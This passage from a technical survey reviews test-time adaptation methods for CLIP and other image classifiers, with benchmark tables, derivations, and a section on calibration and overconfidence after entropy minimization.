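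Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024) also dropped prompt learning in *On the Test-Time Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models*. Their method, MTA, looks for the point where the views' embeddings are densest, and they report that it is more accurate than prompt-based methods.

Strengthening one class is harmful when an image has several correct labels. In *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) show a picture of a desk with a keyboard, phone, remote control, mouse and book, for which TPT made CLIP more confident about the keyboard and less confident about the other objects. Their method estimates the number of labels $k$ from a caption similar to the image, then increases confidence in the top $k$ classes together.

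### What the confidence filter can and cannot do

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, audit the stages that TPT and ZERO share. They rebuilt the common procedure instead of running the published code, then changed one stage at a time on ImageNet-A. Selecting confident views added 18.94 points, averaging them added 2.13, and the gradient step subtracted 0.03.

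The first figure overstates how much selection helps a user of CLIP. It is a rise from about 40% to 59%, but CLIP reaches about 48% on the original images without any crops, so part of the gain only undoes the harm from bad crops. TPT makes its final prediction from the original image, which is why removing the filter lowered its accuracy by only 3.0 points in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*.

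Sukumar and Thayasiyam also derive why selection and the gradient step work against each other. If $p_{jc}$ is the probability that view $j$ gives to class $c$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $N$ views, the derivative of the marginal entropy with respect to that view's logit is

$$\frac{\partial H(\bar p)}{\partial z_{jc}}=-\frac1N\sum_{c'}p_{jc}\,p_{jc'}\ln\frac{\bar p_c}{\bar p_{c'}}.$$

As with ordinary prediction entropy, a nearly certain view contributes almost no gradient. Suppose there are two classes, and two views give the leading class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.61, which average 0.80. The derivatives of the average's entropy with respect to that class's logit are −0.007 for the first view and −0.165 for the second, so the confident view contributes 24 times less. Selecting only confident views therefore keeps those with the least influence on the prompt. The measured −0.03 is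 consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because TPT's optimizer rescales the gradient before applying it.

The audit also examines errors that better selection could fix, where the averaged prediction is wrong but at least one view is right. These make up 49% to 73% of all errors. Across all images, a correct view had lower entropy than an incorrect one 79% of the time. Among the fixable errors, this fell to 50%, which is chance. Sukumar and Thayasiyam used a random half of the views to identify these images and the other half to measure the entropy ranking, to avoid a circular result.

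On those images, selecting views by entropy gave 20.2% accuracy, compared with 17.2% for selecting at random. Selecting with the true labels gave 84.0%, but no real method could come near that, because one of many views will sometimes be right by luck.

Ranking views by Shannon entropy alone ignores the size of each crop, which is already known. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that ranking views partly by crop area raised average accuracy over 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%, with gains on 14. However, they tuned two settings for this rule and none for the baseline, and they could not explain why it works. Crop size also added little once they replaced Shannon entropy with a better score.

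### A loss that matches contrastive training

TPT and ZERO treat every image separately. In *CLIPTTA*, Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025) instead adapt CLIP on batches of 128 images, updating the image encoder's scale and shift parameters without resets. They argue that entropy minimization doesn't match how CLIP was trained, because entropy over classes is the label-free counterpart of cross-entropy over classes, while CLIP learned to match images with the captions in a batch.

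Their replacement gives each image a pseudo-caption, the description of its predicted class. If $\hat t_j$ is the embedding of the pseudo-caption for image $j$, the probability that image $i$ matches it is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{v_i^\top\hat t_j/\tau}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}e^{v_i^\top\hat t_l/\tau}},\qquad L=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}.$$

The loss is still an entropy, but over the $N$ captions in the batch instead of the $C$ classes. The full version adds a corresponding term for choosing an image given a caption, but Lafon and colleagues leave this term out of their main experiments.

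The change matters because a class that the model predicts often appears many times among the captions. Let $q_k$ be the ordinary probability of class $k$ for an image and $N_k$ the number of images in the batch predicted as that class. The total probability of all captions for class $k$ is then

$$w_k=\frac{N_kq_k}{\sum_cN_cq_c}.$$

With two classes, let $d$ be the predicted class's logit minus the other class's logit, and let $q$ and $w$ be the predicted class's ordinary and caption probabilities. Entropy minimization increases $d$ with a gradient of magnitude $q(1-q)d$, while the new loss increases it with a gradient of magnitude $w(1-w)d$.

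Suppose the model predicts "cat" for 112 images and "dog" for 16, each with a probability of 0.9. Under ordinary entropy, each image exerts a force of 0.198, so the total force toward "cat" is seven times the total toward "dog". Under the new loss, each cat image exerts 0.034 and each dog image 0.541. The totals are 3.8 for "cat" and 8.7 for "dog", so the new loss pushes the shared parameters more strongly toward the rarer class. If the model predicts the same class for the whole batch, the force is zero and adaptation stops, which avoids further damage but cannot undo a collapse.

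With only two classes, neither loss can push an individual image away from its predicted class toward the other. With more classes, the new loss can raise a runner-up class faster than the predicted class if the runner-up is common in the batch. Lafon and colleagues see this as a way to correct errors using the rest of the batch.

The complete method, CLIPTTA, also rewards high marginal entropy over the batch and keeps a memory of confident images. The table compares accuracy with ViT-B/16:

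| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.2 | 35.2 | 25.5 | 59.4 |
| Tent | 56.4 | 31.4 | 17.6 | 60.2 |
| SAR | 67.8 | 43.2 | 33.6 | 60.6 |
| CLIPTTA | 80.7 | 52.6 | 41.1 | 63.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the contrastive loss. Average accuracy over four datasets was 48.9% without adaptation, 47.1% with Tent, 58.5% with the contrastive loss alone and 59.6% with the complete method.

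These results show that the loss works well, but not that it works because it resembles CLIP's training. The loss also counteracts dominant classes, and in Nielen and colleagues' experiments, class balancing alone produced large gains on ordinary classifiers. Comparing CLIPTTA with a class-balanced version of Tent would help separate the two explanations. The results also depend on the settings. Lafon and colleagues took ten gradient steps on each batch, which gives Tent more opportunity to collapse. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Tent raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.5% to 26.9%.

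That benchmark also compared several losses for prompt tuning, and entropy minimization performed best, ahead of a contrastive loss. The comparison used views of a single image, which don't provide a varied batch of captions to balance.

### Adapting both encoders, or remembering examples

*BATCLIP* (2024) also learns from batches, but adapts the normalization parameters of both encoders, so the class embeddings change along with the image features. Cache methods leave all parameters fixed. The best known, TDA, stores the embeddings of confident test images under their predicted classes. When a new image resembles stored images of a class, TDA raises that class's score. A second, negative cache lowers the scores of classes that the image is easily confused with. TDA resembles T3A, but adds the evidence from test images to CLIP's text-based scores instead of building new templates.

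Several methods fall in between. DPE gradually adjusts two sets of class prototypes, one for text and one for images. TPS starts over with each image and uses TPT's loss, but it adds a learned shift directly to each class's text embedding, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the text encoder. OnZeta learns image prototypes from the stream and tracks how often it has assigned each class.

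The June 2026 benchmark in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* tested more than twenty methods with ViT-B/16 in a shared codebase. The table gives average accuracy for a selection:

| Method | What it uses | Four ImageNet variants | Ten datasets | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | one image | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| TPT | views, prompt | 59.9 | 65.0 | 25.6 |
| ZERO | views, vote | 60.9 | 64.1 | 23.0 |
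| TPS | views, class embeddings | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| TDA | cache | 58.5 | 66.5 | 27.9 |
| OnZeta | image prototypes, class counts | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| BATCLIP | normalization, both encoders | 57.5 | 64.1 | 30.9 |
| DeYO | normalization | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

The best approach depends on the shift. Views help most on the ImageNet variants, perhaps because a crop can remove a distracting background. They help little against corruptions, since every crop of a noisy image is also noisy. ZERO even lowers accuracy on corrupted images. On specialized datasets, other test images show what the classes look like, and the five most accurate methods all store information from the stream. Normalization parameters matter most for corruptions, as they do in ordinary classifiers.

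*Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) describes cache-based methods as generally stronger than prompt tuning. In the benchmark, this holds on specialized datasets and corruptions, but TPT beats TDA by 1.4 points on the ImageNet variants. Lafon and colleagues also note that TDA's published results on ImageNet variants benefit from settings tuned for each dataset.

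In this comparison, DeYO is more accurate on corruptions than BATCLIP, even though it adapts normalization parameters without changing both encoders as BATCLIP does. BATCLIP took 0.57 seconds per image and 8.5 GiB of memory, compared with 0.35 seconds and 3.8 GiB for TPT. Most gradient-free methods took 0.10 to 0.15 seconds per image.

### Stronger and fine-tuned models

The gains persist but shrink on larger versions of CLIP. Farina and colleagues used ViT-B/16 to select views and the larger ViT-L/14 to vote. This raised average accuracy over ImageNet and its four variants from 70.7% with ViT-L/14 alone to 73.6%, a gain of 2.9 points, compared with 4.6 points for ZERO on ViT-B/16. On the ten specialized datasets, the gain was 0.6 points in both cases.

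Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, tested SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's softmax-based training loss with a sigmoid-based one and starts from much higher accuracy:

| Method | Ten datasets | ImageNet-A | Other three ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 73.9 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| TPT | 74.1 | 46.7 | 75.4 |
| ZERO | 71.4 | 61.8 | 76.0 |
| TPS | 73.7 | 58.5 | 76.7 |

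On SigLIP, ZERO gains 16.8 points on ImageNet-A, more than it does on CLIP, so a stronger model can still benefit from multiple views when the photographs are difficult. Elsewhere the gains are small. On the specialized datasets, all of the seven methods tested except TPT lowered accuracy. On SigLIP, Sheng and colleagues tested only methods that adapt to one image at a time, so it isn't known whether caches would do better there, as they do on CLIP.

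TPT also helps less when the model or its prompt has already been fine-tuned. On a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, TPT improved the average over the ten datasets by 2.0 points with the ordinary prompt and by 0.9 points with a prompt learned by CoOp. On TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained to resist deliberately misleading images, TPT lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 36.0%. ECALP, which spreads labels across a graph of similar test images, raised accuracy to 41.2%.

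## Calibration and overconfidence after adaptation

When a well-calibrated classifier gives its answers a probability of 0.9, nine out of ten of them are right. Entropy minimization raises these probabilities whether or not the answers are right, so an adapted model can be more accurate than before but still overconfident. This matters when people act on the confidence as well as the answer, for example by sending low-confidence scans to a radiologist.

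### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It takes the probability of the predicted class as the model's confidence, sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$. Suppose a model classifies 100 images before and after adaptation, and each time its confidence takes only two values:

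| Model | Confidence | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Before | 0.50 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| After | 0.95 | 80 | 64 | 80% | 15 | 12 |
| After | 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

Adaptation raises accuracy from 70% to 76%, but expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0% to 12%. Confidence also becomes less useful for telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. A randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 74% of the time before adaptation and 59% afterward, counting ties as half.

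Poor calibration and poor ranking need different fixes. In a two-class problem, dividing all logits by the same number changes the confidences but not the order of the images when ranked by confidence. This can correct overconfidence, but it can't make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, point out that ECE depends on the number of bins and that a useless model can score well on it. For example, a model that gives all classes the same probability and whose accuracy is at chance has an ECE of zero. The paper therefore also reports the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, which penalizes uninformative predictions too.

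### Calibration with recomputed statistics

Nado and colleagues recomputed the normalization statistics on each test batch and tested this on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, using 19 corruptions at five severities, and on corrupted records of advertising clicks. On ImageNet-C, their ResNet-50 reached a mean corruption error (mCE) of 60.28%, the best result at the time for a model without extra data augmentation or changes to training. Calibration under corruption also improved. On the advertising data, performance still fell as the corruption grew, though more slowly.

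Computing the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and reusing them for all later batches kept most of the benefit. Batches of 100 images worked nearly as well as larger ones. Even with up to 19 corruptions mixed together, the model was better calibrated than with its stored statistics. Combining the method with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks, improved the results further.

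On ImageNet-C, recomputing the normalization statistics made the model slightly less confident, and it was more accurate at a given level of confidence. Nado and colleagues compare dividing by the batch's standard deviation to using a softmax temperature that is adjusted without labels. Recomputation can therefore raise or lower confidence, depending on whether the corruption reduced or increased the spread of the activations.

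Results on natural shifts were mixed. On ImageNet-V2, recomputing the normalization statistics lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% and its ECE from 8.5% to 6.5%, but its Brier score got worse. For an ensemble, accuracy fell and ECE rose from 2.0% to 2.6%. On ImageNet-A, a DenseNet-121's ECE fell from 40.7% to 29.0%, but its accuracy stayed below 2%, so the model remained far too confident.

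Recomputing normalization statistics at test time worsened both accuracy and calibration for a network pretrained with 300 million additional images. Nado and colleagues suggest that the network's stored statistics already reflected many images resembling the corrupted ones. Schneider and colleagues likewise found little or no gain in accuracy for networks trained on very large datasets.

### What entropy minimization rewards

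Suppose a two-class model is right on 80% of a group of images and gives every answer in the group the same confidence. The table compares the supervised loss, which uses the true labels, with the entropy:

| Confidence | Cross-entropy with true labels | Prediction entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

The supervised loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. Entropy keeps falling as confidence approaches one, so minimizing it rewards overconfidence. Recomputing the normalization statistics doesn't optimize an objective, so it doesn't reward overconfidence in this way.

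*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* measures the effect on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. EATA-C, the paper's own method, is a version of EATA designed for better calibration. All values are percentages:

| Method | ResNet-50: accuracy | ECE | Transformer: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.9 | 12.6 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| New statistics | 33.7 | 2.7 | not applicable | not applicable |
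| Tent | 43.1 | 8.5 | 53.9 | 8.8 |
| SAR | 44.0 | 10.3 | 58.2 | 9.3 |
| EATA | 48.4 | 14.3 | 62.6 | 14.6 |
| MEMO | 23.1 | 19.5 | 45.6 | 35.6 |
| EATA-C | 49.5 | 5.7 | 66.7 | 5.1 |

Recomputing the normalization statistics alone lowers the ResNet's ECE to 2.7%. Tent's entropy step then adds 5.7 points while raising accuracy by 9.4 points. Tent still seems to improve calibration compared with no adaptation, but the improvement comes from the new statistics. On ImageNet-R, new statistics lowered the same network's ECE from 17.7% to 13.4%, but with Tent it was 17.8%. A transformer with layer normalization has no batch statistics to recompute, so nothing offsets the entropy step's effect on calibration.

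The table can't be used to rank all the methods, because Tent was reset for each corruption and MEMO for each image, while SAR, EATA and EATA-C ran through all 15 corruptions without a reset. On Gaussian noise, the first corruption, Tent and EATA had adapted for equally long, and EATA was better calibrated, with an ECE of 10.5% on the ResNet and 10.6% on the transformer, compared with 11.7% and 24.1% for Tent. EATA's higher average ECE may therefore come from adapting for longer.

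More recent measurements also show calibration worsening during adaptation. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and found that ECE tripled from the start to the end of the stream, even though the corruption never changed. On ImageNet-C, *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that Tent lowered error from 55.8% to 51.0% but raised ECE from 5.3% to 12.6%. The paper's own method had both lower error (39.2%) and lower ECE (8.7%) than Tent, so a more accurate adapted model need not be more overconfident.

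The clearest evidence that adaptation can raise confidence without improving accuracy comes from CLIP. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined only ImageNet-A images whose predicted class stayed the same after adaptation. TPT left the predicted class unchanged for 83% of the images. Accuracy on these images could not change, but average confidence rose by 12.9 points and ECE by 10.5. For TPS, which shifts the class embeddings directly, confidence on such images rose by 29.7 points and ECE by 20.3.

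### COME: an option to express doubt

COME, by Zhang and colleagues, still minimizes an entropy but adds an option for "I do not know". It uses $\alpha_k=e^{z_k}$ as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible different sets of class probabilities are. With $C$ classes and $S=\sum_k\alpha_k$, the belief in class $k$ and the remaining uncertainty are

$$b_k=\frac{\alpha_k-1}{S},\qquad u=\frac{C}{S}.$$

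The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to one. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give beliefs of 0.92, 0.03 and 0, with an uncertainty of 0.05. Logits of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 give beliefs of 0.25, 0.18 and 0.12, with an uncertainty of 0.44. The formula works only for logits of at least zero, because a negative logit would give a negative belief. COME minimizes the entropy of all $C+1$ values, so adaptation can increase the uncertainty instead of the belief in any class. It also treats the length of the logit vector as a constant in the gradient step, so the gradient doesn't push all the logits to grow together.

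Zhang and colleagues prove that if $u$ stays within $\delta$ of its source value $u_0$, then

$$\max_k p_k\le\frac{1}{1+(C-1)\,e^{-C/(u_0-\delta)}}.$$

An upper bound on confidence also gives a lower bound on entropy, because $H(p)\ge-\ln\max_k p_k$. But the confidence bound is very weak. For the second set of logits, with $\delta=0$, it is 0.998, and for a thousand classes it is within $10^{-400}$ of 1.

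The definitions give a tighter bound. If no belief is negative, each of the other $C-1$ classes has an $\alpha$ of at least 1, so confidence can't exceed $1-(C-1)u/C$. In the example, this limit is 0.70, which keeps the entropy above 0.35. Both bounds assume that $u$ stays near its source value, which COME's gradient rule encourages but doesn't guarantee.

The main experiments measure ranking instead of ECE. They report a false positive rate, the share of correct predictions that an alarm would flag if set to catch 95% of mistakes. On ImageNet-C, Tent raised a transformer's accuracy from 39.8% to 52.8% but worsened this rate from 67.5% to 70.1%. With COME's loss, Tent reached 61.2% accuracy and a false positive rate of 66.5%.

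Fixing the length of the logits produced most of the average gain in accuracy, reaching 60.9% on its own. The Dirichlet model alone reached 52.7%, no better than ordinary Tent. Combining the two helped most on the hardest corruption, where accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 25.5% when only the length was fixed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested streams that contained images from unknown classes, where an "I do not know" option should be most useful. COME lowered Tent's average false positive rate from 68.3% to 61.6% across six streams, five of which contained such images, but raised it from 63.2% to 64.7% on the one that did not.

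### EATA-C: agreement with a smaller network

EATA-C treats disagreement between the full network and a sub-network as a sign of uncertainty. For each selected image, it creates the sub-network by skipping some layers at random, then trains the sub-network's prediction toward a mixture of both predictions. If the two predictions match, for example with a probability of 0.7 for "cat", this consistency loss is zero and doesn't push the probability toward one. A second term lowers the entropy when both networks predict the same class and raises it when they disagree.

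On the transformer, with a reset for each corruption, the consistency loss alone gave 65.6% accuracy and an ECE of 3.3%, while the entropy term alone gave 53.4% and 4.1%. Together they reached 65.9% and 2.5%. Adding EATA's penalty against forgetting and its image selection left accuracy at 65.9% and raised ECE to 3.3%, but the selection cut the number of backward passes by about a third. Most of the improvement therefore comes from replacing entropy minimization with the consistency loss as the main objective.

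These results support the claim that EATA-C is better calibrated than other gradient-based methods, but recomputing the statistics alone still gave the lowest ECE on ResNet-50. The models were also originally trained with skipped layers. A network trained without them may predict poorly when layers are missing, which would make disagreement less informative.

### TEA: raising the likelihood of test images

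Yuan, Xu and colleagues, in *TEA*, replace prediction entropy with an energy,

$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k},$$

where lower energy means that the model treats an image as more likely. TEA lowers the energy of test images and raises that of artificial images sampled from the model. Without the artificial images, the model could lower the energy of every possible input.

TEA had a small effect on calibration. On CIFAR-10, expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.11% without adaptation and 4.02% with TEA, compared with 5.5% to 6.4% for Tent and SHOT. The paper reports this 0.09-point drop as a relative improvement of 2.43%. The gap in the worst-calibrated bin narrowed more, from 58.0 to 47.4 points. In the COME experiments on ImageNet-C, TEA raised accuracy from 39.8% to 46.9%, but the false positive rate also rose, from 67.5% to 68.3%.

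Yuan and colleagues attribute TEA's better calibration to lower energy introducing uncertainty into each class. The formula doesn't support this, because lowering the energy raises the leading logit most, which increases confidence. If TEA prevents overconfidence, the artificial images are probably the reason.

### Spreading out the class descriptions

With CLIP, the wording of the prompt affects calibration as well as accuracy. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *C-TPT*, compared 80 handwritten prompts and found that some had similar accuracy but very different ECE. Better-calibrated prompts placed the text embeddings $t_c$ of the classes further apart. Yoon and colleagues measured this dispersion as the average distance from the center $\bar t$:

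$$D=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert t_c-\bar t\rVert.$$

Among prompts close to the best accuracy on each dataset, the correlation between dispersion and ECE averaged −0.70 for CLIP's ResNet-50 and −0.76 for ViT-B/16. C-TPT therefore subtracts $\lambda D$ from TPT's loss, where $D$ is the dispersion and $\lambda$ sets its weight, so that tuning the prompt both lowers entropy and spreads the classes apart. Yoon and colleagues report better calibration than with TPT alone across several datasets.

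It is less clear why dispersion should help. The difference between two logits is $v^\top(t_i-t_j)/\tau$, so moving the embeddings apart allows larger differences and higher confidence. Also, the correlation comes from handwritten prompts, and prompts optimized for dispersion may behave differently.

*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) gives another explanation for TPT's overconfidence: the original image, which TPT classifies, may be harder or more ambiguous than the averaged views suggest. It proposes adjusting each view's temperature according to that view's confidence before averaging.

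### Temperature scaling without target labels

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a number $T$, which developers normally choose to minimize cross-entropy on labeled data. If the worked example at the start has two classes, $T=2.12$ lowers the overconfident 0.95 to 0.80 and the well-calibrated 0.60 to 0.55. ECE falls from 12% to about 1%, while accuracy and ranking stay the same. But finding this temperature requires the adapted model's predictions on labeled target data.

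A temperature fitted on source data helps only in part. Jiang and colleagues compared it with a method that needs no labels, zero-shot-anchored entropy calibration (ZAEC). ZAEC looks for predictions whose entropy fell during adaptation and raises the temperature of each one until its entropy is back at CLIP's original level. The table gives averages over four ImageNet variants with ViT-B/16:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%), uncorrected | Source temperature | ZAEC |
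|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.2 | 5.0 | not reported | not applicable |
| TPT | 59.8 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| TDA | 58.5 | 10.9 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| DPE | 63.9 | 22.4 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| TPS | 63.2 | 28.5 | 14.1 | 8.2 |

The source temperature roughly halved calibration error for DPE and TPS, but it raised ECE from 1.5% to 11.0% for TDA on ImageNet-R. ZAEC did better on average, but it also requires running the unadapted model.

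ZAEC relies on the original model's uncertainty being about right. With two classes, it gives each sharpened prediction exactly the confidence the original model had in its own answer, even if adaptation has made the answer more reliable. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, CLIP was underconfident. DPE lowered ECE from 5.1% to 1.7%, and ZAEC then raised it to 5.4%. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) also applies temperature scaling to prompt tuning, with additional computation.

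A fixed temperature is even less reliable when both the model and the corruption change. Nam and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 with Tent on CIFAR-100-C, using a temperature fitted on source data. ECE was 9.6% when each corruption came separately and 51.7% when the corruptions alternated. On CIFAR-10-C, ECE was 22.7% with separate corruptions and 12.9% with alternating ones, so alternating corruptions can raise or lower the error. They do not report Tent's ECE without temperature scaling, so these figures don't show whether it helped.

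SICL estimates confidence without using the size of the logits. It makes 20 random changes to the style of an image's early features and counts how often the prediction stays the same. It then distorts the content and lowers the confidence according to how often the prediction doesn't change. If the prediction stays the same for 18 of 20 style changes and 4 of 20 content distortions, the confidence is $0.9\times(1-0.2)=0.72$. A collapsed model that always gives the same answer gets a confidence of zero.

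SICL had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.5% and 6.6% in the two CIFAR-100-C tests. It had the lowest error in 63 of 72 settings. Like DeYO's patch shuffling, it relies on an assumption about which features should matter, so it would understate confidence where texture or color properly determines the class.

No correction based on scores alone can work everywhere. In the earlier example of the kennel and the clinic, such a correction would assign the same confidence to images with a score of 1 in both places, although the model was always right about them in one and always wrong in the other. Labeling a small random sample of target images would reveal the difference. With 100 labels, the standard error of an accuracy near 76% is about four points, which is small enough to detect severe overconfidence but too large for fine adjustments.

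### Abstaining and raising an alarm

A confidence threshold chosen before adaptation can let through more errors afterward. Suppose a system acts on every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.9 and sends the rest to a person. In the worked example, it acts on 50 images before adaptation and gets 5 wrong, an error rate of 10%. After adaptation, it acts on 80 and gets 16 wrong, or 20%, even though the model is more accurate overall.

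If the system instead sends a fixed share of the least confident predictions to a person, only their ranking matters. Even then, a worse ranking doesn't always make the system worse. The next table applies the average accuracies and false positive rates from the COME experiments to 1,000 images, with an alarm that catches 95% of the mistakes:

| Model | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Flagged | Errors among accepted |
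|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 129 | 30 | 841 | 19% |
| Tent | 158 | 24 | 818 | 13% |
| Tent with COME | 205 | 19 | 776 | 9% |

Tent has a higher false positive rate than the unadapted model, but it makes fewer mistakes, so the system accepts more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. With any of the three models, more than three quarters of the images would still go to a person. Choosing a threshold that catches 95% of the mistakes requires labels, and the right threshold can change as the model continues to adapt.

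Low confidence is a poor warning sign of collapse. When Zhang and colleagues ran Tent on images with severe snow, the model's uncertainty fell quickly, while its accuracy rose briefly and then dropped until the model collapsed. An alarm triggered by uncertain predictions would stop firing just as nearly every prediction became wrong. Counting how often the model predicts each class would reveal the collapse, though a real change in class frequencies could trigger the same alarm.
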